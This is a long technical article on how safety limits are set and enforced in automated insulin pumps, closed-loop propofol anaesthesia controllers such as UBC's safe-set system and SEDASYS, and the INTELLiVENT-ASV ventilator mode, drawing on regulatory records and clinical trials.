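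Other limits restrict which patients can use a controller. In 2019, Tandem's labelling excluded anyone who needed less than 10 units of insulin a day or weighed less than 55 pounds. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026) gives the current minimums as 5 units and 20 pounds. Tandem has also gathered evidence on high insulin use in a 13-week study of 34 adults who planned to use background rates above 3 units an hour (Innolitics, 2023).

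### Insulin on board

The most important limit on repeated doses is probably the subtraction of insulin on board (IOB). If $G$ is current glucose, $G_T$ the target and $F$ the amount by which one unit lowers glucose, the permitted correction is

$D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{G - G_T}{F} - \text{IOB}\right)$

Suppose a person's glucose is 210 mg/dL, the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. Lowering it by 90 takes 1.8 units. If 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active, the rule subtracts them and permits only 0.3. Without the subtraction, the person would have 3.3 active units, enough to lower their glucose to 45, which is dangerously low.

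No sensor measures insulin on board. The software estimates it from the times and sizes of past doses and an assumption about how quickly insulin wears off. Loop, an open-source controller that people with diabetes built for themselves, uses a curve for this. Emerson, James and colleagues reproduce the curve in a paper on learned dosing, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025). At time $t$ after a dose, the insulin acts at a rate of

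$\text{activity}(t) = \frac{S}{\tau^2}\, t \left(1 - \frac{t}{t_d}\right) e^{-t/\tau}$

Here $t_d$ is the time at which the insulin stops acting, $\tau$ determines when its effect peaks, and $S$ scales the curve so that the whole dose has acted by $t_d$.

The assumed curve and duration of insulin action greatly affect how much more insulin the rule permits. Suppose the person in the example took 3 units two hours ago. If insulin wears off in a straight line over four hours, 1.5 units remain and the rule permits 0.3 more. With Loop's curve, set to the same four hours and a peak at 55 minutes, about 0.7 units remain and the rule permits 1.1. With the duration set to two hours, the software counts nothing as active and permits the full 1.8. Omnipod 5 accepts durations from 2 to 6 hours and the MiniMed 780G from 2 to 8. ADCES describes two hours as the setting for the most aggressive delivery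 on the MiniMed.

Insulet limits the consequences of a bad choice by applying this setting only to the bolus calculator. The automatic part of Omnipod 5 uses its own estimate, which the user can't change.

The estimate can also be missing or wrong. If a user discards a Pod (the disposable pump) before the system has confirmed a bolus, the calculator stops working for the duration of insulin action because it no longer has a reliable total. The calculator also subtracts insulin on board only when it has a current glucose reading. Insulin from a syringe is a bigger problem because the pump has no record of it. The instructions for Tidepool Loop, a commercial version of Loop, tell users not to inject insulin while the system is running.

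### Stopping before glucose is low

Stopping insulin once glucose is already low is too late, so Control-IQ acts on a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to a quick-reference sheet on Manuals.plus, the system stops background insulin if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and increases it above 160. Omnipod 5 uses a 60-minute forecast and can pause insulin at any time based on it. Regardless of the forecast, it always pauses insulin when the last reading was below 60 mg/dL.

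An earlier Tandem feature, Basal-IQ, could only suspend insulin. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes two triggers, a current glucose reading below 70 mg/dL or a forecast below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Someone at 135 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute would reach 75 in 30 minutes, so Basal-IQ would stop the insulin while the current reading was still well above 70.

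Medtronic lets users choose the threshold for a similar feature that works when its pump is in manual mode. The 2026 clearance, which Innolitics republishes, permits any value from 50 to 90 mg/dL, again with a 30-minute forecast. The feature also cancels any bolus in progress. The user can weaken this limit considerably, since a setting of 50 leaves very little margin for sensor error.

### Limits on time

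A pump that gives no insulin for hours is either responding to persistent low blood glucose or acting on a faulty reading. Timers limit how long a faulty reading can stop delivery. Basal-IQ resumed delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute window. Medtronic's manual-mode feature suspends delivery for at least 30 minutes and at most two hours.

Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm if insulin delivery has been paused or at its maximum for a long time with little effect on glucose. After a long pause, newer Pods also deliver insulin at a background rate, without using sensor readings, until the user acknowledges the alarm. After a long period at maximum delivery, Insulet tells users to check for a leaking Pod as well as a bad sensor. If insulin is leaking onto the skin, raising the dose is the wrong response even if the sensor is accurate.

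Older Pods required the user to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes after this alarm. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a change that lets users stay in automated mode after acknowledging the alarm (Innolitics, 2025). The old rule gave some assurance that the user had noticed the problem, but it also turned off automatic control when their glucose was already out of range.

### When sensor data stop

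The four systems below differ most in what they do without a sensor. The figures come mainly from ADCES's comparison.

| | Control-IQ | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal target (mg/dL) | 112.5–160 | 100–150, in steps of 10 | 100, 110 or 120 | 110, 120 or 130 |
| Automatic correction | One bolus an hour at most, if the forecast is above 180 | Small doses every 5 minutes | Bolus up to every 5 minutes, if glucose is above 120 | Bolus up to every 5 minutes, if glucose is above target |
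| No sensor data | Programmed rate after 20 minutes | Reduced automation after 20 minutes | Fixed rate from the algorithm, then manual mode unless the user enters a fingerstick reading | Doses based on fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then no insulin |

When Omnipod 5 stops receiving glucose data, it delivers either the user's programmed background rate or its own baseline rate, whichever is lower. If it had already paused insulin when the data stopped, it stays paused for up to 40 more minutes, or an hour in total, before it resumes. It sounds the first alarm after an hour without data.

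Users of the iLet don't choose insulin settings, so the device has no programmed rates to return to and no manual mode. Without a working sensor, it can dose from fingerstick readings for three days, provided the user keeps entering them. After that it delivers no insulin until the sensor is back, which supports ADCES's view that a backup plan for insulin is vital. The device still displays recent doses, which can help someone plan injections.

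### Limits that adapt

Omnipod 5 recalculates its baseline at each Pod change, at least every three days, from the total insulin delivered over the last few Pods. The first Pod has no history, so the system estimates the baseline from the user's programmed rates and puts an extra limit on its five-minute adjustments. The next Pod can use insulin history if the system has collected at least 48 hours of it. After a 30-day gap, the process starts again.

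The cap on automatic delivery, which is four times the baseline, also adapts. If the baseline rises from 0.6 to 0.9 units an hour, the cap rises from 2.4 to 3.6. This is sensible for a growing teenager but less helpful for someone who needed extra insulin during an infection and has now recovered, because the cap may stay high until data from later Pods replaces the record of that extra insulin. The stop at 60 mg/dL is useful because it stays fixed when the baseline changes.

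The iLet adapts more of its dosing. It adjusts background insulin as it collects data, and learns how much to give for meals that the user announces as "usual", "more" or "less". ADCES advises new users to eat mostly usual-sized meals at least four hours apart in the first week, so that the device can separate the effect of one meal from that of the next. ADCES also warns against getting extra insulin by announcing a meal that the user isn't eating. A false announcement adds a dose now and distorts what the device learns about later meals, which makes low glucose more likely.

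### Who sets which limit

| | Maker | Clinician, with the patient | User, day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Target ranges, stopping point, caps on automatic doses | Weight, daily insulin, background rates, correction factor | Sleep and exercise modes, meal doses |
| Omnipod 5 | Stop at 60 mg/dL, cap on automatic delivery | Target, maximum bolus, bolus settings | Activity mode, meal doses |
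| MiniMed 780G | List of available targets, range of 8–250 units a day | Target, duration of insulin action | Temporary target of 150 mg/dL, meal doses |
| iLet | Dosing rule and nearly all limits | Starting weight, choice among three targets | Meal announcements, pausing delivery |

The last two columns overlap, since patients can change many clinical settings themselves. The maker's limits are more firmly separate, but users may not know which limits they can't change. For example, a cautious parent might lower Omnipod 5's "Max Basal" setting to protect a child overnight, but it affects only manual mode. Insulet's manual explains this, though the name makes the setting easy to misunderstand.

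Clinicians also find ways around fixed limits. Control-IQ has no target designed for pregnancy, when doctors want glucose lower than usual. In a trial with 91 pregnant women, those assigned to the system kept it in sleep mode for most of the day because that mode had the lowest available target range, 112.5–120 mg/dL. They also used progressively more aggressive dosing settings. FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnancy in April 2026 without any change to the software. The workaround was reasonable, and the trial tested it before it became a recommended use. But it shows that a fixed target constrains dosing less than it seems to when people can change the other numbers used to calculate the dose.

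### Limits that patients wrote

People with diabetes were building automated insulin delivery systems before they could buy them. OpenAPS, which Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand launched in 2015, published its safety rules in a reference design and in open code, so anyone could read and criticise them. The software ran on a small computer that sent the pump temporary background rates. These rates expired, typically after 30 minutes, so if the computer crashed, the pump automatically returned to its normal schedule. By default, the code capped each temporary rate at the lowest of three values: a maximum chosen by the user, three times the highest rate in their daily schedule, and four times the current scheduled rate.

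Commercial systems now use similar ideas. Omnipod 5's cap is also a multiple of a personal baseline. If the twiist pump, which runs Loop, goes more than 15 minutes without sensor data, it returns to programmed rates within 30 minutes. Its users still set the maximum background rate themselves, and ADCES lists the recommended value as five times their highest programmed rate.

The nonprofit Tidepool brought Loop to market as a regulated product, which FDA cleared in 2023. Tidepool narrowed the choices that the home-built version allowed. Users can set the controller's target range anywhere from 87 to 180 mg/dL, and a "glucose safety limit" from 67 to 110 mg/dL. Larger corrections need the user's confirmation, whereas Control-IQ delivers them automatically.

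The evidence for these guardrails came from people who were already using the home-built Loop or about to start. Only 175 of the 872 participants were in the group that matched the intended product, which included people who were at least six years old and had settings inside the guardrails at least 90% of the time. Innolitics (2023) reports that their average time in range rose from 62% to 70% over six months, while their median time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.23%. Severe lows fell from 84 in the three months before the study to 23 in the first six months of follow-up.

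That fall is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and people often change treatment after a bad few months. The fall is also weak evidence about the guardrails themselves. The 175 people did spend less time below 54 than the wider groups of new and existing users (median 0.36%), but they already had that advantage at the start, so the difference may come from who chose cautious settings rather than the settings themselves.

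### Learning preferences from a patient's records

In all these systems, users have to work out which setting will produce the result they want. Emerson and colleagues propose PAINT, a learned controller that lets users mark the result they want instead. They have tested it only in simulation.

The patient looks at a past glucose trace and draws a line underneath it, from −1 where things were far from their goal to +1 where they were close. A neural network learns to predict the line from glucose and dosing data, then scores the rest of the patient's records. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only past records, then adjusts a baseline policy that the researchers have already trained to reduce glucose risk. In each state $s$, the adjusted policy $\pi$ tries to maximise

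$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s)-\pi_0(s)\right)^2$

$Q$ is the expected future score, $\pi_0(s)$ is the baseline dose, and $\lambda$ is a slider that lets patients choose how strongly their preferences count.

Emerson and colleagues say this keeps preferences from producing dangerous behaviour, but the second term penalises departures from the baseline without capping them. If each extra unit of insulin raises $Q$ by $m$, the best dose under the formula exceeds the baseline by $\lambda m/2$. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the departure, and the formula sets no upper limit on $\lambda$. They call the baseline "verifiably safe", but that is too strong for a policy that is itself a trained network.

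The tests used three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child) and replaced hand-drawn lines with formulas. Across common goals, PAINT reduced glucose risk by 15% compared with a PID controller. But when the goal was less time in low glucose, its overall risk score was very slightly worse than PID's. In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, but the policy gave the extra insulin after the meal instead of before it. The researchers suspect that doses before meals varied too little in the training records for the policy to learn from them.

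PAINT needed only about two days of labelled data to improve on the untuned policy, and performance fell sharply only when every label was reversed. This tolerance for wrong labels helps patients who make mistakes, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence, at least when they conflicted with the baseline.

The most worrying test concerned "compression lows", the false drops in glucose readings that occur when someone lies on their sensor. Controllers often respond by cutting insulin that the person needs. Emerson and colleagues rewarded higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes, and insulin delivery after these false drops rose by about a third. But a real fall that fast would also trigger the reward, and extra insulin would then be dangerous. A fixed stop at 60 mg/dL would eventually halt delivery, but it couldn't remove the insulin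 already given during the fall.

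## How are limits set for anaesthesia?

Most experimental anaesthesia controllers infuse propofol, which, like insulin, cannot be removed from the body once given. It acts within minutes, and too much can stop a patient's breathing or halve their blood pressure. Engineers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) have therefore gone further than the caps and timers of insulin pumps. They calculate in advance the states from which turning down the pump can still protect the patient, and a separate safety system takes over before the patient leaves those states.

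### What the controller measures

The controller regulates depth of hypnosis, or how deeply unconscious the patient is. No sensor measures this directly, so a monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into an index from about 100 (awake) down to 0. The recommended range during surgery is 40 to 60, and most closed-loop systems aim for 50, according to *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018). The UBC controller uses the PID formula, so it is not a learned controller.

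The index can rise because the surgeon has stimulated the patient, even when the drug concentration is steady, and the reading can also be noisy or disappear. *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, by van Heusden, West and colleagues, describes a typical operation in which an electrical cutting tool blocked the reading after 14 minutes and the propofol syringe ran out after 27. They expect temporary failures like these in most cases. In *Digital twin for the formal analysis of a depth of anesthesia controller*, AbdElSalam, Bensalem and colleagues (2025) designed a controller to tolerate noisy readings and tested it on a virtual patient, using software to check its behaviour against written rules during each run.

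### Why the index isn't enough

A patient's index can be exactly 50 while their blood pressure is dangerously low. Yousefi and colleagues cite a study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85 in whom propofol had half its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 mg/l, but half its maximum effect on hypnosis only above 7 mg/l. Those patients received no opioid. An opioid makes propofol much more effective at keeping patients unconscious, so the gap is smaller in ordinary surgery. But blood pressure also responds more slowly than the brain does, so it can still be falling after the index has settled.

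Propofol also slows breathing and can block the airway. During general anaesthesia a ventilator usually breathes for the patient, and the UBC limits cover only the drug and blood pressure. A lightly sedated patient breathes unaided, so a sedation device also needs limits based on breathing and blood oxygen.

### The therapeutic window

A drug's therapeutic window is the range of concentrations high enough to work and low enough to be safe. For propofol given with the opioid remifentanil, van Heusden and colleagues set it at 1.5 to 8 mg/l at the "effect site", the part of the drug model that represents the brain. The lower limit comes from clinical studies. Patients tend to wake at about 1.6 mg/l once the infusion stops, and about 2.7 mg/l gives a 95% chance of no response when they also receive remifentanil. The upper limit is less certain, and the researchers say only that effects on the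 circulation probably determine it. The window also depends on the opioid, because suppressing the response to stimulation without one can take 10 to 15 mg/l.

Anaesthetists can't measure these concentrations during surgery, so software predicts them from the infusion so far and a model of the average patient, much as an insulin pump estimates how much insulin is still active in the body. A patient's actual concentrations can therefore be outside the window even when the predicted ones are within it.

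The UBC team says the window is "not a clinical hard bound" and expects unusual patients to reach its limits. In 45 operations with the system, at least two did. One patient reacted when the team inserted the breathing device, and the controller raised the predicted concentration to 8 mg/l. A cap there would have reduced the risk of an overdose. The other patient cleared propofol slowly and reached the lower limit with an index still below 40, which meant the anaesthesia was too deep. Holding the concentration at 1.5 mg/l meant giving more propofol to a patient who already had too much, so the team lowered the limit to 1 mg/l. Software can enforce the window strictly during control, but a clinician has to be able to move it.

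The limit on blood pressure has a weaker clinical basis. Yousefi and colleagues tested limits of 30%, 40% and 50% on the fall from starting pressure in nine simulated patients. The controller could get every patient to sleep only with the 50% limit, which they used in the rest of the study. For someone with a mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg, that permits a fall to 45, well below the 65 at which many anaesthetists would already be treating it. The 50% limit shows what the method can do, but it isn't a safe standard of care. In a later paper, *A formalized safety system for closed-loop anesthesia with pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic constraints* (2019), Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues acknowledge that limiting blood pressure slows the start of anaesthesia and that sensitive patients may need another drug to raise their pressure.

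### The safe set

Being within the limits now doesn't mean that a patient can stay there. Let $x$ be the patient's state, which includes the drug concentrations in the blood, other tissues and effect site. Let $K$ be the states within every limit and $U$ the permitted infusion rates, here 0 to 600 ml an hour. The safe set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, is

$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some } u(t) \in U \text{ keeps } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \in [0,\tau]\}$

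where $x_0$ is the state at the start and $\tau$ is the length of the operation. This is a precise version of the set $S$ in the operating envelope.

A state is outside the safe set only if every permitted infusion schedule fails to keep the patient within the limits. In *Benchmark Problem*, Gan, Dumont and Mitchell (2014) simulated one schedule for an 11-year-old child from two starting states, both within the limits. The child stayed within the limits from only one of them. The other state could still be in the safe set, because a different schedule might have worked.

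Inside the safe set, the ordinary controller chooses the infusion. Near the edge, the safety system mixes in its own choice:

$u = (1-\zeta)\,u_{\text{ordinary}} + \zeta\,u_{\text{safe}}$

The weight $\zeta$ rises from 0 to 1 as the patient approaches the edge, which avoids rapid switching between the two. Engineers can add this layer to any controller, and shields for learned policies work similarly.

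### Why the pump has to stop early

A simplified example shows how far the safe set can be from the limit. Let $P$ be the concentration in the blood and $E$ the concentration at the effect site, which follows the blood with a delay:

$\frac{dE}{dt} = k(P - E)$

Suppose that once the pump stops, the blood concentration falls from $P_0$ at the same rate, so $P = P_0 e^{-kt}$. If $E$ starts below $P$, it keeps rising for a while and peaks at

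$E_{\max} = P_0\,e^{-(1 - E_0/P_0)} \quad \text{after} \quad t = \frac{1 - E_0/P_0}{k}$

The example sets the limit at 4.1 mg/l. In *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues treat roughly that concentration as equivalent to a 50% fall in blood pressure for people aged 40 to 59. The example sets $k$ to 0.456 per minute, the rate these researchers published for the brain, although blood pressure responds more slowly.

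| Blood when the pump stops (mg/l) | Effect site when the pump stops | Later peak at the effect site | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | No |
| 8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | No |

In the third row, the effect-site concentration is well below the limit and the pump has already stopped, but the concentration still passes the limit and peaks about 80 seconds later. With 8 mg/l in the blood, the pump must stop before the effect-site concentration exceeds about 2.65. If the pump stopped only at 4.1, the concentration would reach 4.9. But with 5 mg/l in the blood, an effect-site concentration of 3 is safe, so no single cut-off on $E$ suits both cases.

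The real calculation has more variables and must also include lower limits that stop the patient from waking. For a small model, engineers can search for a safe infusion from each starting state in a grid. Gan and colleagues point out that this soon becomes impractical as models grow. One version of their model has six dimensions, so a grid with only 20 values in each would contain 64 million states. Researchers instead approximate the set of safe starting states, preferably with a smaller set that lies within it, so that errors make the system more cautious.

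### One envelope for every patient

All of this assumes that the engineers know how the patient will respond, and they don't. Yousefi and colleagues started with blood-pressure models of ten at-risk patients, each fitted to that patient's recorded response to propofol. They assumed that a new patient would match one of the models, without knowing which. The cautious solution is to keep only the states that are safe under all of them:

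$S_{\text{all}} = \text{Viab}_1 \cap \text{Viab}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{Viab}_p$

They proved that one override rule protects every patient in the collection, provided that propofol affects all of them in the same direction and its effect differs between patients only in strength and timing.

A single envelope for everyone means that the most sensitive patient limits the dose for all. For nine of the patients, the researchers also had models of hypnosis, so they could simulate whether the controller got them to sleep. It succeeded in all nine when each patient had a separate envelope and the fall in blood pressure was limited to 50%. With the single envelope, it kept blood pressure safe but failed to get most of them ready for surgery.

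The remedy is to discard models that the patient's readings contradict, which the researchers call falsification. If the measured fall in pressure differs from a model's prediction by more than 17 percentage points, the software drops that model and recalculates the safe set from the rest. Suppose three models predict falls of 15%, 30% and 48% after a few minutes, and the measured fall is 20%. The third model is off by 28 points, so the software drops it. The worst remaining prediction is 30%, so the pump can give more propofol. The readings contain too little information to identify the right model, but the software doesn't need to identify it. If readings are missing, the software discards no models and the envelope stays narrow.

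With this addition, all nine simulated patients reached an index between 40 and 60 while staying within the pressure limit. The first few minutes of recordings from real patients also contained enough information to rule out the outlying models.

The simulation was a favourable test, though. Each simulated patient came from the same collection that the safety system used, so the correct model was always available. The 17-point threshold was the largest error between the models and the ten patients' readings, so the system could never discard the correct one. A new patient might match none of the models. Surgery can also raise blood pressure for reasons unrelated to propofol, and a reading taken then could wrongly eliminate the model that protects a sensitive patient. Yousefi and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say it needs further research where its assumptions fail.

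### How the safe set compares with other methods

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues compared the UBC method with two alternatives on models of 44 patients. An explicit reference governor leaves the controller alone but moves its target gradually, so that the predicted response never breaks a limit. Model predictive control, which many insulin systems use, includes the limits when it plans each dose. All three methods kept all 44 patients within the same limits on concentration and blood pressure. They differed in how long they took to get patients to sleep:

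| Method | Average time (minutes) | Slowest patient (minutes) | Average propofol used (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference governor | 7.1 | 30.9 | 19.2 |
| UBC safe set | 5.3 | 11.6 | 17.2 |
| Model predictive control | 4.3 | 7.2 | 15.8 |

Half an hour is clinically unacceptable, and even seven minutes can delay the team in securing the patient's airway. Predictive control was fastest, but this may be partly because of its underlying controller, which the researchers tuned to resemble the PID controller but didn't match exactly. Predictive control also made the infusion rate oscillate rapidly in some patients. It relies on a model of a typical patient, so it is least reliable for unusual patients, who are the most likely to reach a limit. With both predictive control and the safe set, some patients became too lightly anaesthetised again after falling asleep, which risks awareness during surgery.

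The reference governor failed in a stranger way with a simulated patient who cleared propofol slowly. When the predicted concentration reached its lower limit, the governor lowered the target index. Surgical stimulation then raised the patient's index, and the controller, trying to bring it down to the lowered target, gave far more propofol than it would have given with no safety system. The researchers call this an overdose, although the predicted concentration stayed within the limits.

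The researchers treated the models behind the limits as known, so the comparison offers little evidence about the problem of unknown patients. The three methods guaranteed only that the predictions would stay within bounds.

### SEDASYS

SEDASYS, the best-known automated propofol device to reach the market, was much simpler. Made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, it kept patients drowsy but responsive during colonoscopy and examinations of the gullet and stomach. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated the starting dose, monitored the patient and limited the infusion. It didn't adjust the dose to reach a target brain index. The FDA approved it only for adults who were healthy or had mild illness. Patients who were pregnant, had a full stomach or had certain allergies couldn't use it.

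The first maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases. The machine also buzzed a handset for the patient to squeeze, and used the responses to limit increases. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not stop the infusion. Ethicon left that decision to the doctor because the cause might be a reflex that should not be treated by reducing propofol. UBC's engineers did make blood pressure a limit on the drug.

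Most of these limits did not apply to a button that gave an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram. Only a 90-second wait between doses could block it. If the patient had stopped breathing, the machine warned against using the button but still delivered the dose. Pressed as often as allowed, the button could add as much as 167 micrograms per kilogram a minute, more than twice the cap on the first maintenance rate. In the main trial, clinicians used it in 77% of colonoscopies with the device, and it supplied 27% of the propofol.

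That trial assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or to the usual sedatives. The main measure was how far blood oxygen fell below 90%, multiplied by how long it stayed there. In colonoscopy, the average was 18 with SEDASYS and 99 with usual care, and 5% of SEDASYS patients had a drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of those given usual care. The difference in the other procedure was too small to be conclusive. But 12 of 496 SEDASYS patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 with usual care. These numbers are small, but the machine was designed to let staff without anaesthesia training give propofol, and deep sedation was the main hazard of doing so.

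An outside panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to support approving Sedasys. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that FDA rejected the device the following year and that the company appealed. Europe and Canada approved it in May 2010. FDA approved it in May 2013, but required one trained team member to manage sedation and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional to be on site for emergencies.

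Ethicon could have had the second condition lifted by completing two studies. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would have kept the condition in place. The other would have followed 7,430 patients and counted rescues by anaesthesia professionals. One rescue meant failure if poor training had caused it. Two meant failure whatever the cause, because one rescue in 7,430 patients still gives 99% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but two do not.

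FDA never got those answers. Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS in 2016, and FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. The company denied that safety was a factor. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* attributes the withdrawal to weak sales and the way American hospitals are paid. The device cost $150 to $200 per case, against at least $600 for an anaesthesia professional, but insurers paid for the professional separately, while the cost of SEDASYS came out of the hospital's fixed fee. The narrow range of permitted patients also hurt sales. One hospital had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and regretted losing it. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes a serious recall in 2015 to unapproved disinfectants that damaged the plastic casing, not to a fault in dosing.

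### What is authorised in 2026

SEDASYS no longer has US approval. Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM* lists the decision as APWD, FDA's code for a withdrawn approval. The record lists Scott Laboratories as the applicant, but that doesn't mean the device is back on sale.

The approval status of systems that adjust propofol to a brain index is less certain. Van Heusden and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none was commercially available, and in late 2021 Hosseinzadeh and colleagues still described routine clinical use as a goal. By then, researchers had used UBC's controller on more than 100 patients in studies, but had tested its safe-set layer only in simulation. No worldwide register of authorised devices exists, so these papers can't rule out that some country has approved such a system.

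Two simpler kinds of automation are more common in operating theatres. Target-controlled infusion pumps use a drug model to reach a concentration that the anaesthetist selects, but they get no feedback from the patient (Soltesz, van Heusden and Dumont, *Models for control of intravenous anesthesia*). Some anaesthesia machines do use feedback, but they measure gas concentrations rather than brain activity. GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, which the FDA approved in 2022, measures the anaesthetic and oxygen in the patient's exhaled breath and adjusts the supply to hold both at levels the anaesthetist has chosen.

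## How are limits set for breathing support?

Patients who can't breathe well enough alone, perhaps because of pneumonia or a head injury, may need a ventilator to push gas into their lungs through a tube. The ventilator supplies oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, but the force it uses can injure the lungs. Its limits therefore have to cover its effects on the lungs as well as the levels of gas in the blood. Several of these limits come from randomised trials that counted deaths, which is stronger evidence than most insulin and propofol limits have.

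### The settings and the injuries they cause

Tidal volume is the size of each breath. Clinicians set it in millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which they calculate from height and sex because lungs don't grow when a person gains fat. At 6 ml/kg, someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg gets 420 ml per breath. At 20 breaths a minute, the minute volume is 8.4 litres. Minute volume largely determines how much carbon dioxide leaves the body.

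Between breaths, the ventilator keeps some pressure in the lungs so that the small air sacs don't collapse. Doctors call this positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) and measure it in centimetres of water (cmH2O). Driving pressure is the extra pressure above PEEP that inflates the lungs, and plateau pressure is the total once they are full. A PEEP of 8 and a driving pressure of 14 give a plateau of 22. In some modes the clinician sets the volume and the pressure depends on how stiff the lungs are, while in others the clinician sets the pressure and the volume varies. The clinician also sets the share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% to 100%.

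Large breaths overstretch the lungs, and high pressure can tear them. Too little PEEP lets air sacs collapse and reopen with every breath, which also damages the lungs. High oxygen concentrations can harm the lungs over time. The breathing muscles are also at risk, according to the trial protocol *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*, so doctors try to let patients breathe for themselves as early as possible.

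A setting that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. Smaller breaths protect the lungs but leave more carbon dioxide in the blood, which makes it acidic.

### What the trials settled

The best-supported limit is on tidal volume in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe injury affecting most of the lung. In 2000, the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, compared breaths of 6 ml/kg with the traditional 12 ml/kg in 861 patients. About 31% of the small-breath group died, against 40% of the others. The small-breath group also had a lower cap on plateau pressure (30 cmH2O instead of 50), so the trial can't show how much each limit contributed.

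The patients who received large breaths had better blood oxygen for the first few days than those who received smaller breaths, but more of them died. A controller that set breath size based on blood oxygen would have given the large breaths, even though they were more dangerous.

The evidence for low tidal volumes is weaker in patients without ARDS. A Dutch trial compared low with intermediate tidal volumes in 961 of these patients, and both groups had a median of 21 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28. Many units still use 6 to 8 ml/kg for everyone, which is a reasonable precaution.

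The best level of PEEP remains disputed. An ARDS Network trial in 2004 found no clear difference in deaths between higher and lower levels. In 2017, a trial with 1,010 patients tested higher PEEP together with recruitment manoeuvres, which are short periods of very high pressure meant to reopen collapsed lung. Within 28 days, 55% of the patients treated this way had died, compared with 49% of the control group. Oxygen targets are also unsettled. A British trial of about 16,500 patients, published in 2025, found almost the same death rate with a saturation target of 90% as with usual care. Higher driving pressure predicts death in pooled trial data, but sicker lungs are stiffer and need more pressure, so this doesn't prove that capping it saves lives.

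### A closed-loop ventilator on the market

INTELLiVENT-ASV is an automatic mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators. It uses hand-written rules, so it isn't a learned controller. A clinician sets target ranges for carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and for blood oxygen saturation, measured by a pulse oximeter. The software then adjusts minute volume, PEEP and oxygen to bring both readings to the middle of their ranges.

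The starting targets depend on the condition the clinician selects. The table combines the trial settings in The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal by intensive-care doctors, with limits from Hamilton Medical's *HAMILTON-C6 INTELLiVENT-ASV Operator's Manual* (2021).

| Condition selected | Starting targets | PEEP | Permitted shift in saturation target (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carbon dioxide 35–45 mmHg, saturation 92–96% | Automatic or manual | −5 to +4 |
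| ARDS | Saturation 88–94%, with about 20% more ventilation | Automatic or manual | −2 to +4 |
| Chronically high carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide 45–55 mmHg | Manual | −2 to +5 |
| Brain injury | Carbon dioxide about 35 mmHg, saturation 95–99% | Manual | −2 to +2 |

The carbon dioxide range also depends on the pressure in use, so the designers can accept more carbon dioxide when removing it would put more pressure on the lungs.

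Clinicians can lower the carbon dioxide target by as much as 20 mmHg or raise it by up to 10, because exhaled carbon dioxide only approximates the blood level, which is normally 3 to 5 mmHg higher. In Hamilton Medical's example, a patient's exhaled carbon dioxide reads 38 mmHg, in the middle of the target range, but a blood sample shows 60. The clinician lowers the target by 15, and the ventilator increases ventilation until the blood level reaches the mid-40s. But the same shifts are available for every condition. For a patient with a brain injury, lowering the target by 20 would aim for about 15 mmHg, and if the sensor was accurate, carbon dioxide that low could dangerously reduce blood flow to the brain.

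Clinicians can also switch each of the three controls to manual. Automatic PEEP stays between 5 and 24 cmH2O, with a default ceiling of 15 that the clinician can change. Automatic minute volume stays between 70% and 200% of normal for the patient's size. The cap on a single breath is looser, at 1.5 times the upper alarm limit for tidal volume. If a clinician sets that alarm at 10 ml/kg, the cap is 15 ml/kg, well above the volume that did harm in the 2000 trial. The button that sets most alarm limits automatically does not set the upper tidal volume limit, so someone has to choose it.

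### Faster up than down

Hamilton Medical's software can raise the oxygen setting faster than it can lower it, because a patient without enough oxygen can die within minutes. This is the reverse of insulin pumps, which can stop delivery at once but face tight limits on giving more. The software can raise the oxygen setting by 10% of its current value every 30 seconds, but can lower it by only 5% every minute. Going from 40% oxygen to 100% therefore takes about five minutes, and returning to 40% takes about 18. Five minutes is too slow in an emergency, so if the patient's blood oxygen saturation falls far enough, the software goes straight to 100% oxygen and sounds an alarm.

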